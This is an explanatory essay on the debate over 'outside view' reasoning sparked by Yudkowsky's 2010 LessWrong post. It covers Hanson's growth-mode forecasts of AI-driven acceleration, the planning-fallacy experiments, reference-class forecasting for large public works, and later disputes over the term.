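# Yudkowsky's "'Outside View!' as Conversation-Halter" and the misuse of reference classes

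## What the 2010 post argued and how Hanson replied

In February 2010, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher on the risks of artificial intelligence, published the essay *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter* on LessWrong, a forum about reasoning. Psychologists had found that people predict their own projects badly when they think through the details, and do better when they ask how long similar projects took before. Some writers had begun to use that finding to settle questions about the far future, including whether self-improving machines will transform the world. Yudkowsky thought the finding could not settle such questions, and he disliked people citing it as a reason to stop talking. He was arguing against both Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and a LessWrong user who posts as taw.

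A forecaster takes the inside view by reasoning about the details and causes of the specific case, such as the plan, the obstacles and the likely steps. To take the outside view, the forecaster sets those details aside and relies on statistics from a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo drew the distinction in a 1993 paper.

A single case belongs to many reference classes, and its probability can depend on which one is used. In 1949, the philosopher Hans Reichenbach called this the problem of the reference class, in a passage that *On the Reference Class Problem* (2014) reproduces.

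Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about foom, a rapid, local rise of one self-improving AI system far beyond all rivals. Yudkowsky expected it. Hanson also thought a sudden acceleration was likely, but in the economy as a whole. People used the word "Singularity" for both events.

### The dispute before 2010

Hanson and Yudkowsky had been debating the outside view since at least October 2005, on the extropy-chat mailing list. In *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Hanson (2005) asked whether people overestimate technical change because they imagine the process that would produce an innovation instead of looking at how long similar innovations took. Yudkowsky (2005) replied under the same title that an outside view needs data close to "independent and identically distributed", meaning repeated draws from one unchanging source. In practice, that requires knowing what happened the last dozen times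 somebody tried pretty much the same thing. No such record existed for the arrival of AI, so he thought there was no outside view of it.

Hanson proposed a reference class of all the occasions on which someone predicted an event and said that nothing else was like it. One could then count how often those events happened, and how late. Yudkowsky objected that Hanson had a good idea of the answer before choosing the class, and asked why he didn't use predictions by people whose names end in N. Hanson replied, again in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* (2005), that one can do statistics on any dataset, and that inside views are wrong so often that a rough outside view usually beats them. Neither man changed his position much in the next five years.

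In June 2008, Hanson applied the method to AI in *Outside View of Singularity* (Hanson 2008). He listed four past jumps in growth and inferred that another would come abruptly. He expected it to leave only moderate inequality, because early adopters seemed to have gained less from each jump than from the one before. He saw nothing in that record like an AI in a basement taking over the world. He closed by warning that people would find excuses to reject this sort of estimate.

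Yudkowsky (2008) replied with a dialogue in *The Outside View's Domain*. Plato argues that waking comes from sleep and sleep from waking, so life must likewise come from death, and our souls exist in the house of Hades. An invented character, Phaecrinon, objects that life and death are different from waking and sleep. Plato, who has heard about the research on forecasting, treats every difference Phaecrinon names as special pleading, like a software manager's explanation of why this project will be on time. Phaecrinon asks why life is not more like a candle, which burns down and does not light again the next day. He says that two people with different "self-evident" reference classes have no way to continue the argument, whereas two people arguing about internal causes at least share a subject, and events may eventually test their claims.

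Yudkowsky also gave Plato some good arguments. If people may argue over reference classes, the software manager will claim that their project belongs with those that were delivered on time. Plato also has the last word. He says that a dispute can be easier to conduct from the inside view and still end in agreement on something foolish, and that either of two clashing outside views might be more reliable than the best inside view.

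Hanson (2008), in *Parsing The Parable*, complained of getting a parable instead of plain speaking. He had not said that his outside view was the only one, or the best, or that it trumped anybody's inside view. He granted that uncertainty weakens an outside view, because people disagree about which cases to include, which variables to use and what model to fit. But he argued that uncertainty also weakens inside views, because people must pick a few factors as important and guess how the rest vary, and they disagree about that just as much. He saw no general rule that inside views become more valuable than outside views as uncertainty grows.

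In the comments on that post, Yudkowsky ranked precise inside views first, such as an aerospace engineer's calculations from known laws. Outside views based on many similar cases came second, and imprecise inside views, where the forecaster understands some of the causes but cannot calculate the result, came last. He put his own thinking about AI in the last group. This implies that a proper outside view of AI would beat his own reasoning, so his case depends on there being no such view. He argued that there was none because statistics do not carry over to a process with different causes. Hanson agreed that comparisons weaken as things differ more, but he saw no sharp cutoff. He thought two things need only share some useful abstraction to be worth comparing, and that social science had plenty of abstractions that leave out causal detail.

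taw came to the subject the following year. taw (2009), in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, liked the method but had run straight into Reichenbach's problem. Climate scientists belong to mainstream science, which is usually right. taw could also class them with "highly politicized science" or with scientific prophets of doom, whose records taw thought much worse, and found no clear criterion for choosing. The difficulty goes away only if people agree on the class in advance, as they reasonably can with the cost of public works. A commenter offered the case of a bear: most land mammals are not dangerous, and most carnivorous predators are. (taw answered that most carnivorous predators are tiny insects, so that class is the safer of the two.)

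In this thread, in late November 2009, Yudkowsky remarked on how often arguments among aspiring rationalists turn into "reference class tennis", where each side answers the other's class with one that favours its own conclusion. The phrase is at least three months older than the essay. He explained the habit by suggesting that people's hunches come partly from unconscious pattern-matching, and that when they try to share a hunch, they point to cases that look similar.

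By January 2010 taw sounded surer. A new post classed belief in the Singularity with other beliefs in the coming of a new world, good or evil, and gave that class a consistent success rate of 0%. It put cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them later, in a class with other promises of eternal life and gave it the same rate. Several readers pointed out that the industrial revolution did bring a new world. One put taw's skepticism in the class of beliefs that the future will be just like the past, gave that class a success rate of zero too, and added "PONG". Yudkowsky wrote in the same discussion that choosing one class out of a hundred to predict events 20 years away amounts to assuming the conclusion. He called the practice a conversation-halter and expanded on the complaint at length in February.

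### The argument of the essay

Yudkowsky uses "conversation-halter" to mean an argument meant to stop further argument instead of answering it. Yudkowsky (2010) had listed ten of them in *Conversation Halters* a few days earlier, including the appeal to humility ("How can we know?") and the appeal to unquestionable authority. He thought each was a bad argument, but he was more interested in the penalty each attaches to continuing the discussion. After an appeal to humility, for example, anyone who keeps talking commits the sin of pride.

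Yudkowsky allowed that an argument may stop when replicated experiments with large effects have settled the exact question, or when one side keeps pushing an improbable idea and, despite repeated chances, offers no evidence for it. People may also stop because they have run out of time, but he thought they should then say so rather than pretend the matter is closed.

The essay then gives a case where the outside view does justify ending the discussion. Yudkowsky imagines a file on students' homework, modelled on real experiments. Student X1 planned to finish 10 days before a deadline and finished 1 day before. The next month, X1 planned to finish 9 days early and finished 2 days early. The file has 157 other cases like these, and another 121 in which asking students to picture the specifics made them more optimistic. A new student, X279, whom nobody has tested, planned to finish the last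 three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. X279 now plans to finish the next one 8 days early. The forecast should be 1 day, and when X279 begins to explain why this time will be different, the right response is to offer a bet.

Yudkowsky considers this reasonable because there are many past cases, and they resemble the new one as closely as they resemble each other. Nobody picked the new case by a different criterion, and roughly the same forces seem to be at work each time, even if no one knows what they are. He compares it to drawing one more ball from a barrel that has already yielded many similar balls. This "same barrel" condition is a looser version of what he had demanded in 2005. When it holds, it supports a forecast. Ignoring X279's explanations needs further support, which comes from the 121 cases in the file where thinking about specifics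 made things worse.

To make this check, Yudkowsky asks what people think they know and how they think they know it, and he applies both questions to self-improving AI. Without the labels, Hanson's evidence is a list of four growth modes (brains, hunters, farmers and industry), periods in which brain size, population or economic output doubled at a roughly constant interval. From these Hanson projects a new mode that doubles every week or two. Yudkowsky finds the projection interesting but unconvincing, because the cases are too different from one another. His main objection is to the next step, in which, as he reads Hanson, everyone should accept the estimate and resist adjusting it for anything they believe about the inside of a self-improving AI. The only evidence offered for that rule is the homework data, a few hundred cases that have no established connection to the four growth modes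 behind the estimate.

He also argues that people would learn which reference class was the right one only from the outcome they had wanted it to forecast. If he had to play reference class tennis, he would put self-improving AI in a class with the divides between nonlife and life and between evolution's designs and human ones. In that class, people who expect things to go on much as before end up looking far too conservative. Hanson's class includes the invention of agriculture, and taw's includes the apocalypse of Daniel. If one AI system leaves all the others behind, everyone will say that it was like the origin of life and unlike agriculture. If the whole economy accelerates, they will say that it was like agriculture, and if nothing happens, they will say that it was like the apocalypse of Daniel.

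Yudkowsky prefers the weak inside view, causal reasoning that yields only rough, qualitative predictions. His example is that some AI will eventually foom. He holds that this is a different sort of claim from a student's prediction of finishing "10 days before deadline", so the experiments on overconfident planning are not evidence against it. That seems fair, but a vague prediction is also very hard to prove wrong. One commenter asked why Yudkowsky's institute existed if he could only say "eventually". Yudkowsky replied that his probabilities peaked 20 to 40 years ahead and then fell off with a long tail. In 2005 he had told Hanson that anyone who tried to pin a quantitative prediction on the date was "just... plain... screwed". A broad distribution is less specific than a date, but it is still quantitative, and his was not based on a set of similar past cases either.

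### Whether Hanson was trying to stop the argument

Yudkowsky makes two claims without separating them. The first is that four growth modes, or a list of failed prophecies, are a poor guide to self-improving AI. The second is that Hanson and taw were using the outside view to shut down discussion. Either claim could be true without the other, since someone can use a good reference class to silence an opponent or propose a bad one in good faith.

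The claim about Hanson's conduct rests on the closing paragraph of his June 2008 post. He writes that "excess inside viewing" usually continues even after people learn that outside viewing works better, because it shows off their inside knowledge. They justify it by calling the current case exceptional, as people did with the dotcom economy, so he says to expect "excuses" for treating the next singularity as an exception too. He ends by asking for "a wary open mind".

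Yudkowsky quotes all of this, including the last sentence, but paraphrases it as telling us to accept the estimate "flat", which Hanson did not write. Hanson told readers to discount a type of argument, and when challenged at the time he denied that his analysis trumped the alternatives. The part of Yudkowsky's complaint that holds up is about the word "excuses". A reader who accepts that word has a reason to distrust any objection before hearing it, and a discreditable motive to attribute to whoever raises it. Yudkowsky said in 2008 that this passage, more than the growth comparison, annoyed him enough to write a parable, and Plato's answers to Phaecrinon caricature it.

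The charge fits taw better, because a success rate of 0% leaves no room for further argument. But taw invited readers to suggest a reference class in which such technologies do well, while doubting that this would lead anywhere, and also asked whether the outside view might fail badly in some situations.

Hanson replied in the first comment under the essay. He wrote that he had put more time than most into engaging Yudkowsky's arguments, and had kept at it long after June 2008, so it was unfair to describe him as wanting argument-gathering to end. He then argued that inside and outside views lie on a continuum and differ in the kind of abstraction people use. People nearer the outside end use surface features whose value is widely known, while those nearer the inside end use more internal abstractions and longer chains of inference. The key issue anywhere on the continuum, he said, is how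 well grounded the abstractions are. His main criticism had been that Yudkowsky's abstractions were inappropriate, and making that criticism continues the conversation.

Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson usually does not halt discussion, but maintained that the 2008 post had done so and that taw had been more blatant. He also asked how a discussion should proceed after someone claims to have the better reference class because its abstractions are closer to the surface. He proposed listing the underlying events as bare facts and seeing how much they imply about the case at hand. He thought agriculture would then imply rather little about AI. Hanson proposed going through the abstractions and asking how reliable and how ambiguous each one is, and how people who relied on it before had fared. He named "intelligence" and "self-improving" as two that needed this scrutiny. Yudkowsky had no problem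 with the proposal phrased that way. The two procedures are similar, though each man would have liked to start by examining the other's terms.

A third participant rejected the complaint about halting, arguing that Hanson believed Yudkowsky's causal story used poorly grounded abstractions and could therefore predict that more of the same would not change his mind. Saying so was not "logically rude" (a breach of the norms of fair argument), the participant thought, and it even told Yudkowsky which arguments might work. Hanson added that by "excess" he had meant relying too much on the inside view, and that he had no objection to exploring it. Yudkowsky thought that forbidding reliance "on pain of loss of prestige" was hardly better, since people could then discuss his arguments but not take them seriously. The same participant answered that calling anyone's evidence weak carries this threat.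 That seems right, because if a low opinion of the evidence counts as a penalty for speaking, nobody can disagree about evidence without halting the conversation.

The claim about evidence fared better in the thread. One commenter argued that an ideal reasoner uses everything it knows, so setting some evidence aside makes sense only as a correction for a bias. Anyone who wants to set aside inside reasoning about AI should first show that the bias affects that reasoning, and experiments on optimistic planners do not obviously show this. Hanson replied that both views are partial, and that anyone warning against overusing one kind of evidence has to talk about less than all the evidence. His reply is enough to justify a warning, but he did not say how much to discount inside reasoning, which was what the commenter had asked.

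The thread also included an exchange of competing outside views on whether to expect peaceful aliens. Hanson thought the obvious outside view of future contact was the record of previous contacts. One reply was to plot those contacts against the technology of the parties, find that they grew more peaceful as technology advanced, and extrapolate to super-peaceful aliens.

### Scoring past disputes

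In the comments on taw's 2009 post, Hanson had already suggested a way to get beyond this. He wanted to collect a history of disputed topics, code each for the features that people cite in such arguments and for who now appears to have been right, and run a full statistical analysis. He was "pretty skeptical" that the weak inside view would do well but said he would defer to systematic data, which he noted was itself taking an outside view of the question. In February 2010 a commenter on Yudkowsky's essay returned to the idea, suggesting that someone gather disagreements in which one side relied on a vague similarity and see how often each side was right. The commenter said they didn't have time to do the work.

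Yudkowsky answered that the selection of cases could decide the result. Supporters of the outside view might take the best predictions on record and say that an outside view "could" have made them, choosing the right reference class only afterwards. They might also include every crank prophet in the inside view's average. He also worried that historical cases are famous partly because they broke with the past, so using them would be unfair to anyone who bet on continuity. Supporters of the inside view, in turn, could search a crowd for the one person who happened to be right. Even restricting the search to disputes would leave out the many cases where the answer was too obvious for anyone to argue about. He wanted the method to be open to inspection, and both sides to say what they expected before anyone looked at the cases.

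Yudkowsky expected that as a new case became less like the old ones, predictions would get worse and a competent outside view would do steadily worse relative to a competent weak inside view. He also expected people who appeal to historical similarity to disagree with one another, as Hanson and taw had about the Singularity.

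## Experiments and project records: what was tested and what the term came to cover

In the 1970s, Daniel Kahneman persuaded officials at Israel's Ministry of Education that high schools needed a course on judgment and decision making. His team included teachers, psychology students and Seymour Fox, a curriculum expert and dean of the Hebrew University's School of Education. After about a year they had an outline, a couple of chapters and a few trial lessons, and Kahneman asked everyone to write down how long a draft of the textbook would take. The answers ranged from one and a half to two and a half years. He then asked Fox how long other teams had taken from the same stage. Fox said that about 40% of them never finished, and that he couldn't think of one that had finished in less than seven years or taken more than ten. He rated the present team slightly below average. Kahneman recalls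 in *Beware the 'inside view'* that the group debated this for a few minutes and then carried on. The book took eight years and was never used.

Fox's own written estimate had been about two years, although he knew how the other teams had done. Kahneman found this the most instructive part. He calls the accuracy of the seven-to-ten-year forecast "surely a fluke" and says it should not count as evidence for the method. He defends the outside view on the general grounds that the statistics of a well-chosen class show roughly where the answer lies. In *A Short Course in Thinking About Thinking*, a talk to technology executives, Kahneman (2007) said that choosing the class was straightforward in this case but often raises many difficulties.

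Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, told the same story, and their definition of the outside view requires past cases that resemble the new one "in relevant respects". Deciding which respects are relevant takes some idea of what causes the outcome. Kahneman also treats the resulting estimate as a starting point. For example, someone guessing the height of a woman from New York should begin with the average for women there, then guess higher on learning that her son is the starting center of his high school basketball team. This is a milder rule than the one Yudkowsky thought Hanson was proposing.

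### The planning experiments

The psychologists Buehler, Griffin and Ross ran most of the experiments behind the homework example in Yudkowsky's essay. *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"* (1994) starts with a study of 37 University of Waterloo students who were finishing an honours thesis. The 33 who finished during the study had predicted, on average, that they would need 33.9 more days, but they took 55.5. The students also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave.

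Students also underestimated how long smaller jobs would take. Another 104 students each named a school task and a personal one, such as fixing a bicycle, they meant to finish within a week. They expected to need five or six days and took nine to eleven, even without counting the tasks they never finished. The half who knew the researchers would check their accuracy were just as optimistic as the rest. When 78 other students thought aloud while predicting, 71% of their thoughts were plans for the task and 7% were about their own past.

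All this supports the claim that people planning their own work are too optimistic and seldom look back. Buehler and colleagues tested whether looking back improves the forecast, using 123 students who had one or two weeks to complete a one-hour computer tutorial. One group made a prediction without any prompting. A second group first recalled how close to the deadline they had finished similar assignments. A third group recalled this too, worked out when they would finish if they kept to their usual pattern, and described how that might happen. The averages, in days from the first session, were as follows.

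| | No prompting | Recalled the past | Recalled it and applied it to this task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 5.5 | 5.3 | 7.0 |
| Actual time | 6.8 | 6.3 | 7.0 |
| Average size of error | 1.8 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Finished by predicted time | 29% | 38% | 60% |

Recalling past assignments had almost no effect by itself. Applying those memories to the forecast removed the average optimism but left the typical error as large as before, because students who were now too pessimistic balanced those who were still too optimistic. The students did not simply adopt their past record. They remembered finishing such assignments about 1.3 days before the deadline but finished this one almost four days before it. On the reported averages, a forecast made only from those memories would have been about two and a half days too late, while unprompted students' forecasts were 1.3 days too early. So in this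 experiment a pure outside view would have been less accurate on average than the students' own plans. Buehler and colleagues did not know why the students finished so much earlier than usual. The students may have misremembered, or the tutorial may have differed from ordinary coursework in some unnoticed way.

In the last experiment, 123 other students predicted when people from the unprompted group would finish. These observers paid more attention to past performance and possible obstacles. Their predictions were 1.7 days too pessimistic, and their typical error was no smaller than that of the people doing the work.

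These results complicate the summary from which many LessWrong readers learned of the research. Yudkowsky's *Planning Fallacy* (2007) describes two later studies by the same psychologists. In one, people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail expected to finish more than a week before Christmas, while people who only gave a date expected to finish four days before. Both groups finished three days before. In the other, Japanese students expected to finish an essay ten days before the deadline, finished one day before, and said they usually finished one day before. Yudkowsky calls this "the power of the outside view over the inside view".

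The essay study supports him, since the students' past record matched the average result. The shopping study supports a narrower claim, that detail can make people more optimistic. As he describes it, neither group consulted its past, so the study compares a detailed inside view with a quick guess. The 121 extra cases serve the same purpose in his 2010 essay. He also writes that experienced outsiders are often "much more accurate" than the people doing the work. The observers in the 1994 paper were fellow students rather than experienced outsiders, and they were less optimistic but not more accurate.

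The students' forecasts were still badly biased, but they contained a lot of information. Students who predicted a later date for their thesis tended to finish later, with a correlation of 0.77 (1 would be perfect). It seems wasteful to discard that information. A forecaster could keep each student's own estimate and add the average delay found in earlier cases.

In *Using Our Past to Predict Our Future*, a dissertation supervised by Buehler, Friesdorf (2020) asked participants how late they had finished past projects compared with their own predictions. Earlier researchers had asked about deadlines instead. In two studies with 322 people, participants reported finishing slightly later than predicted on average, but knowing this did not make their next prediction less optimistic. Friesdorf then led 1,425 participants through the steps of reference-class forecasting in four studies. Optimistic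 bias was lower in three of them, so Friesdorf's description of the method as promising seems about right.

### Large projects

Yudkowsky wrote in 2007 that the outside view would work for personal planning and some small organisations, but not for "messes on the scale of the Denver International Airport", which opened 16 months late and $2 billion over budget. Planners were already trying it on projects of that kind. Bent Flyvbjerg and two colleagues had developed reference-class forecasting while studying how inaccurate demand forecasts for large public works were. The American Planning Association endorsed the method in 2005. *From Nobel Prize to project management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) describes its first use in managing a project, a proposed second tram line in Edinburgh.

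The forecaster first chooses a class of finished projects broad enough to give meaningful statistics and similar enough to the new one to be informative. The forecaster then compares each project's final cost with the estimate on which it was approved, ranks the overruns, and decides where the new project belongs in that distribution, without having to guess what will go wrong. Suppose that half of the past projects overran by more than 20% and one in five by more than 50%. Planners with a £100 million estimate should budget £120 million if they will accept an even chance of overspending, or £150 million if they will accept only a one-in-five chance.

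Famous overruns can't replace such a list. Sydney's planners estimated that the opera house would cost $7 million, and a scaled-down version cost $102 million. The builders of the Channel Tunnel planned to spend £4.9 billion, and by 1994 expected to spend at least £10 billion. People remember these projects because they went so wrong, and a class made up of them would make any new project look bound to go far over budget. A useful class also has to include projects that came in on budget.

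Later users of the method have included the planners of London's Crossrail, according to the chapter *The outside view*. *Looking Outside*, in strategy+business, reports that researchers compared the official forecast for a multibillion-dollar railway, which they called the "A-Train", with simple statistics from similar ventures and got a very different answer. The gap is a good reason to distrust the official forecast, but it does not by itself show which forecast is more accurate.

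Optimism may not be the only cause of the overruns. A comment on Lovallo and Kahneman's article *Delusions of Success* praises their account of optimism but argues that they underrate the deliberate "cooking" of forecasts to get ventures started. This hardly matters for a planner, because past overruns reflect both lying and honest error, and a correction based on them covers both. It matters more for the argument about AI, because if promoters knew their numbers were too low, their overruns are weak evidence of how well people reason when they look at the details and try to get the answer right.

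### Telling a new case from an ordinary one

Kahneman and Lovallo thought that decision makers have a strong tendency to treat their problems as unique. Buehler and colleagues had evidence of how people maintain this view despite past delays. Students who finished the computer tutorial late rated their reasons as more temporary (4.5 against 3.0 on a seven-point scale) and more specific to that kind of assignment than students who finished on time. A student who explains every delay this way can be late many times and still see no reason to expect another delay. But the researchers pointed out that such explanations may be true. People with more stable lives may finish on time more often, and they would be right to credit stable causes.

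Yudkowsky's claim that some cases really are new therefore sounds like the excuse of a planner whose project is about to run late. A reader can partly distinguish the two by asking whether earlier cases had the feature said to make this one special. Kahneman's team had made good progress in its first year, but presumably so had many of the teams that took seven years or gave up. If projects with the feature did no better than the others, the feature is no reason to depart from the average. If no earlier project had it, there are no statistics on its effect, which has to be judged by reasoning about causes.

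In 2021 Yudkowsky turned part of his "same barrel" condition into a rule about when to use the term "outside view". If a new case differs from the members of a class more than they differ from one another, a forecaster who compares it to them is drawing an analogy and should not call it an outside view. One reader replied that even treating this year's Christmas shopping as another draw from the same source is a judgment, though a much easier one than any about AI. Another weakness is that a new case meets the rule more easily when the class is more varied. Hanson's growth modes range from the growth of animal brains to modern industry, and it isn't obvious that self-improving AI differs more from industry than industry does from brains. Yudkowsky therefore also needs his other requirements, that the class be large and its members closely alike.

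The planning research meets those requirements. The forecasters had many comparable cases, they knew which way people usually err, and the results came in within weeks for the students and years for the railways. Nobody in these studies had to forecast an event without precedent or rely on a reference class of only four cases. A critic of Yudkowsky can fairly cite this research when asking him to name a specific difference between AI and earlier technologies and give a reason to think it matters, but cannot use it to show that his answer is wrong.

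### How the term spread

In a 2017 book on when people may trust their own judgment over that of experts and markets, Yudkowsky complained that the outside view was discouraging people from forming causal models at all. One of his examples was the founder of a company that made a physical product, which he disguised as "Snowshoes". The founder noted that most companies in a related industry, "Flippers", were not very large, and concluded that he shouldn't expect his own to grow larger than the average one. Yudkowsky replied that customers used the two products for quite different purposes. He asked how many owners of existing Snowshoes would be better off with the new ones, a question that seemed to the founder too much like fantasy.

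They also disagreed about prices. Flippers came in a Basic version and a preassembled Deluxe version, which sold for much more although assembly was easy. The founder had used these prices to work out what he could charge. Yudkowsky thought it unwise to rely on a price difference that nobody could explain. Perhaps the few Deluxe buyers didn't care about price, or were hard for a new company to reach. The founder replied that it would be too easy to make up an explanation, which is a reasonable worry. Yudkowsky admitted that most people explain things badly.

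Yudkowsky warned readers that his account of these conversations was unfair and biased, and he did not report how the company did. Even so, the example shows a real misuse. Under Kahneman's procedure, the average Flippers company would be a sensible first guess, but the founder stopped there instead of adjusting it for what he knew about his customers. Yudkowsky still recommended the outside view for Christmas shopping and similar cases.

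Other people were using "outside view" for methods that had little to do with past cases. Daniel Kokotajlo, who works on forecasting AI, had once urged people to use the outside view far more, but in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021) he wanted them to stop using the phrase. From what he called a "fuzzy memory" of hundreds of conversations, he listed the things people described as outside views. Besides reference-class forecasting, they included extending a trend, averaging several methods, deferring to experts or markets, shifting an estimate to correct for a suspected bias, and distrusting an idea because it sounds like science fiction. His list of inside views was almost as mixed, and one model of when advanced AI will arrive appeared on both lists.

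Kokotajlo guessed that only about 20% of uses of "outside view" involved a reference class, but his main objection doesn't depend on the figure. He objected that reference-class forecasting had earned a good reputation in the research, and people were using that reputation to support whatever else they called an outside view. For example, someone might say that people in their community are biased towards expecting AI soon, and so move their own estimate later "in accordance with the outside view". They choose the size of the adjustment by intuition and haven't looked for biases in the other direction. Kokotajlo referred readers to Yudkowsky's 2017 book, *Inadequate Equilibria*, for a longer argument against mixing inside and outside views by intuition.

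Kokotajlo did not object to most of the methods and thought each was appropriate in some cases. He asked people to name the one they were using: "reference class forecasting", "trend extrapolation", "deference", "anti-weirdness heuristic", or "analogy" when there are few cases or they are only loosely similar. Yudkowsky predicted that people would start calling everything reference-class forecasting instead. Kokotajlo replied that this would still be an improvement, because the term prompts people to ask which class is being used and why.

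A later reviewer of Kokotajlo's post thought it well written but disagreed with its main point. The reviewer had found the broad distinction extremely helpful, considered many of the listed uses valid, and noted that people also misuse "truth" and "entropy" without anyone proposing to give those words up. On LessWrong, tabooing a word means avoiding it for a while to see what one meant by it, but Kokotajlo had asked for a permanent ban. The reviewer preferred advising people to consider being more specific and to ask others what they meant. Kokotajlo called this version very sensible but stood by the stronger one. He thought they disagreed partly about whether the slogan helped or harmed actual conversations, and suggested polling the community.

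Another reviewer agreed that the term "outside view" overstated the strength of Hanson's argument from growth modes, but kept using both "outside" and "inside." For this reviewer, outside reasoning looks for patterns and inside reasoning looks for mechanisms, and neither is better by definition. That seems a useful way to sort arguments. It also avoids assuming that scientific support for one kind of outside view carries over to the rest, which is the assumption Kokotajlo most wanted people to drop. Writers on LessWrong were still linking to his post in discussions of AI risk in January and June 2026.

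One defender of the term "outside view" gave an example from AI that uses it with some care. In the years before 2021, people often said that AI had recently reached the intelligence of an insect, at about the time computers reached the processing power of an insect's brain. They inferred that human-level AI would arrive with human-level computing power, perhaps soon. The defender pointed out that in 1990 the roboticist Hans Moravec had already described insect-level intelligence as a recent achievement, and that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had dated it to the 1970s. Judging by those cases, clever people form this impression of quite different machines, so it deserves less weight. The defender used the cases only to question one step in someone else's forecast, since two or three are far too few to predict when human-level AI will arrive.

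## Historical series: growth modes and sudden technological jumps

Hanson's forecast of a new growth mode also rests on very few cases, though each covers a long stretch of history. *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998) uses 54 estimates of world product, the total value of what people produce, going back to two million BC. The economist Brad De Long had estimated the older figures from population, since people lived close to subsistence for most of history and more output meant more people. Hanson replaced the earliest of these with newer population estimates that drew on genetic evidence.

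In his account, one growth mode gives way to another when a small, faster-growing part of the economy becomes large enough to set the pace for the whole, which happens very rarely. His first model simply adds several exponential curves together, one for each mode. In the version of May 2000, it has these modes:

| Mode | Doubling time | Began to dominate | Speed-up over the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
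| Animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | |
| Hunters | 230,000 years | 2 million BC | 148 times |
| Farmers | 860 years | 4700 BC | 267 times |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1730 | 15 times |
| Industry | 15 years | 1903 | 4 times |

Unlike the other rows, the first measures the growth of the largest animal brains rather than production. Hanson included it as the growth that mattered before there were people. He had trouble interpreting the 58-year mode, which seemed to appear only because a simple sum of curves cannot reproduce a gradual change.

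Yudkowsky quoted these doubling times in *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, but treated the 58- and 15-year figures as the start and end of a single industrial mode. That leaves three speed-ups, of about 148, 267 and 57 times. If the next speed-up is similar in size to one of these, the economy will go from doubling every 15 years to doubling every 37, 20 or 96 days. Yudkowsky gave Hanson's projection as "1-2 weeks", which is shorter than all three.

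The shorter figure probably comes from Hanson's second model, which combines an old economy x and a new one y by the formula (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). When a is 1, this is the plain sum, and a higher value makes the new economy take over more suddenly. In Hanson's best fit, farming replaced hunting abruptly (a = 2.4), while industry replaced farming so gradually (a = 0.094) that it would not overtake it until 2020. The 15-year doubling time then reflects a mixture of farming and industry, and industry by itself doubles every 6.3 years. This model has no unnamed mode, and it gives a next doubling time of 1.3, 2.1 or 2.3 weeks. So Yudkowsky seems to have combined the history from one model with the forecast from the other.

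Hanson's own figures also varied. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson 1998), a June 1998 message to a mailing list, gave a range of one month to four years. The first model in the 2000 paper, with the unnamed mode left in, gives a range of 18 days to four years. *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 IEEE Spectrum article for general readers, has growth speeding up by 60 to 250 times and the economy then doubling in "a week to a month". But dividing 15 years by 60 and by 250 gives 91 days and 22 days. Dividing 6.3 years instead gives 38 and 9 days, so he may have carried over the doubling time from the second model. At the start of the article, Hanson says he expects a change more dramatic than the industrial revolution. On his blog, he called this a bit too bold and said that his last draft had only said such a change "may" come.

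### How much rests on three ratios

To forecast from these speed-ups, Hanson assumed that each is an independent draw from the same distribution. If so, the next one has a one-in-four chance of being larger than all three earlier ones and a one-in-four chance of being smaller than all of them. There is therefore only an even chance that the next doubling time will fall between 20 and 96 days. One of the three ratios also compares animal brains with human populations, and excluding it leaves two.

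The looser claim still holds that if growth speeds up again as it did before, the economy will double in months or less. The date of that transition is much less certain than the speed of growth after it. Hanson counted how many times the economy doubled in each era. If industry lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, the next transition is already overdue. If it lasts for about 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the transition will come around 2075.

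Hanson tested both models by fitting them only to data from before 1900. The first model, the plain sum, then predicted that world product would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, and it grew 37-fold. The second model, which he preferred and which fitted the full series slightly better, predicted 22-fold. Its estimate of industry's doubling time stayed almost the same (6.4 years), but it put the changeover in 2060 instead of 2020. The first model did well, but the test concerns growth within the industrial era, and neither model has predicted a transition in advance. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity* complained that people arguing about this noisy data, including Hanson, had rarely measured quality of fit systematically.

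*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) reprints the long exchange the two began in November 2008. In it, Yudkowsky asked how surprised Hanson would be if the series of growth modes just stopped. Hanson did not claim much certainty, and put the chance that the series would not continue roughly as before at between a quarter and a half.

### Why the first to grow might gain less

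None of these doubling times counts against foom, because the dispute was about who would get the growth. Hanson saw a less than 1% chance that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from almost powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put the chance at over 10%.

*Outside View of Singularity* gives three possible reasons why early adopters gained less from each transition than from the one before. First, later growth modes fit fewer generations into each doubling of the economy, so if a head start lasts a fixed fraction of a doubling, the leaders have fewer generations in which to outbreed everyone else. Second, people have become better at sharing information. Where lineages cannot learn from one another, a good idea spreads only when those who have it displace those who don't. Third, groups that depend on each other find it harder to displace each other. Britain began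 the industrial revolution but gained little on the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe as a whole gained a good deal on outsiders.

Hanson admitted that the first reason would weaken if generations got shorter, as they surely would for software that can be copied. He considered the other two fairly robust. One commenter disagreed about information, arguing that outsiders can easily copy a new way of farming or a new machine, but a company can keep an AI's code on its own server. More data about farming would not answer this objection.

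In November 2008 Hanson added a more recent comparison, Douglas Engelbart's research team. Engelbart saw in 1962 that people could use computers to build better tools for building tools, and by 1968 his team was demonstrating the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. If a small group could ever improve its way to dominance, this one had an excellent start, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. Yudkowsky found the comparison with self-improving AI "flabbergasting". He thought the crucial factor was how quickly a competitor can use its output to improve itself, and that this explained why human brains took over the world and Engelbart did not.

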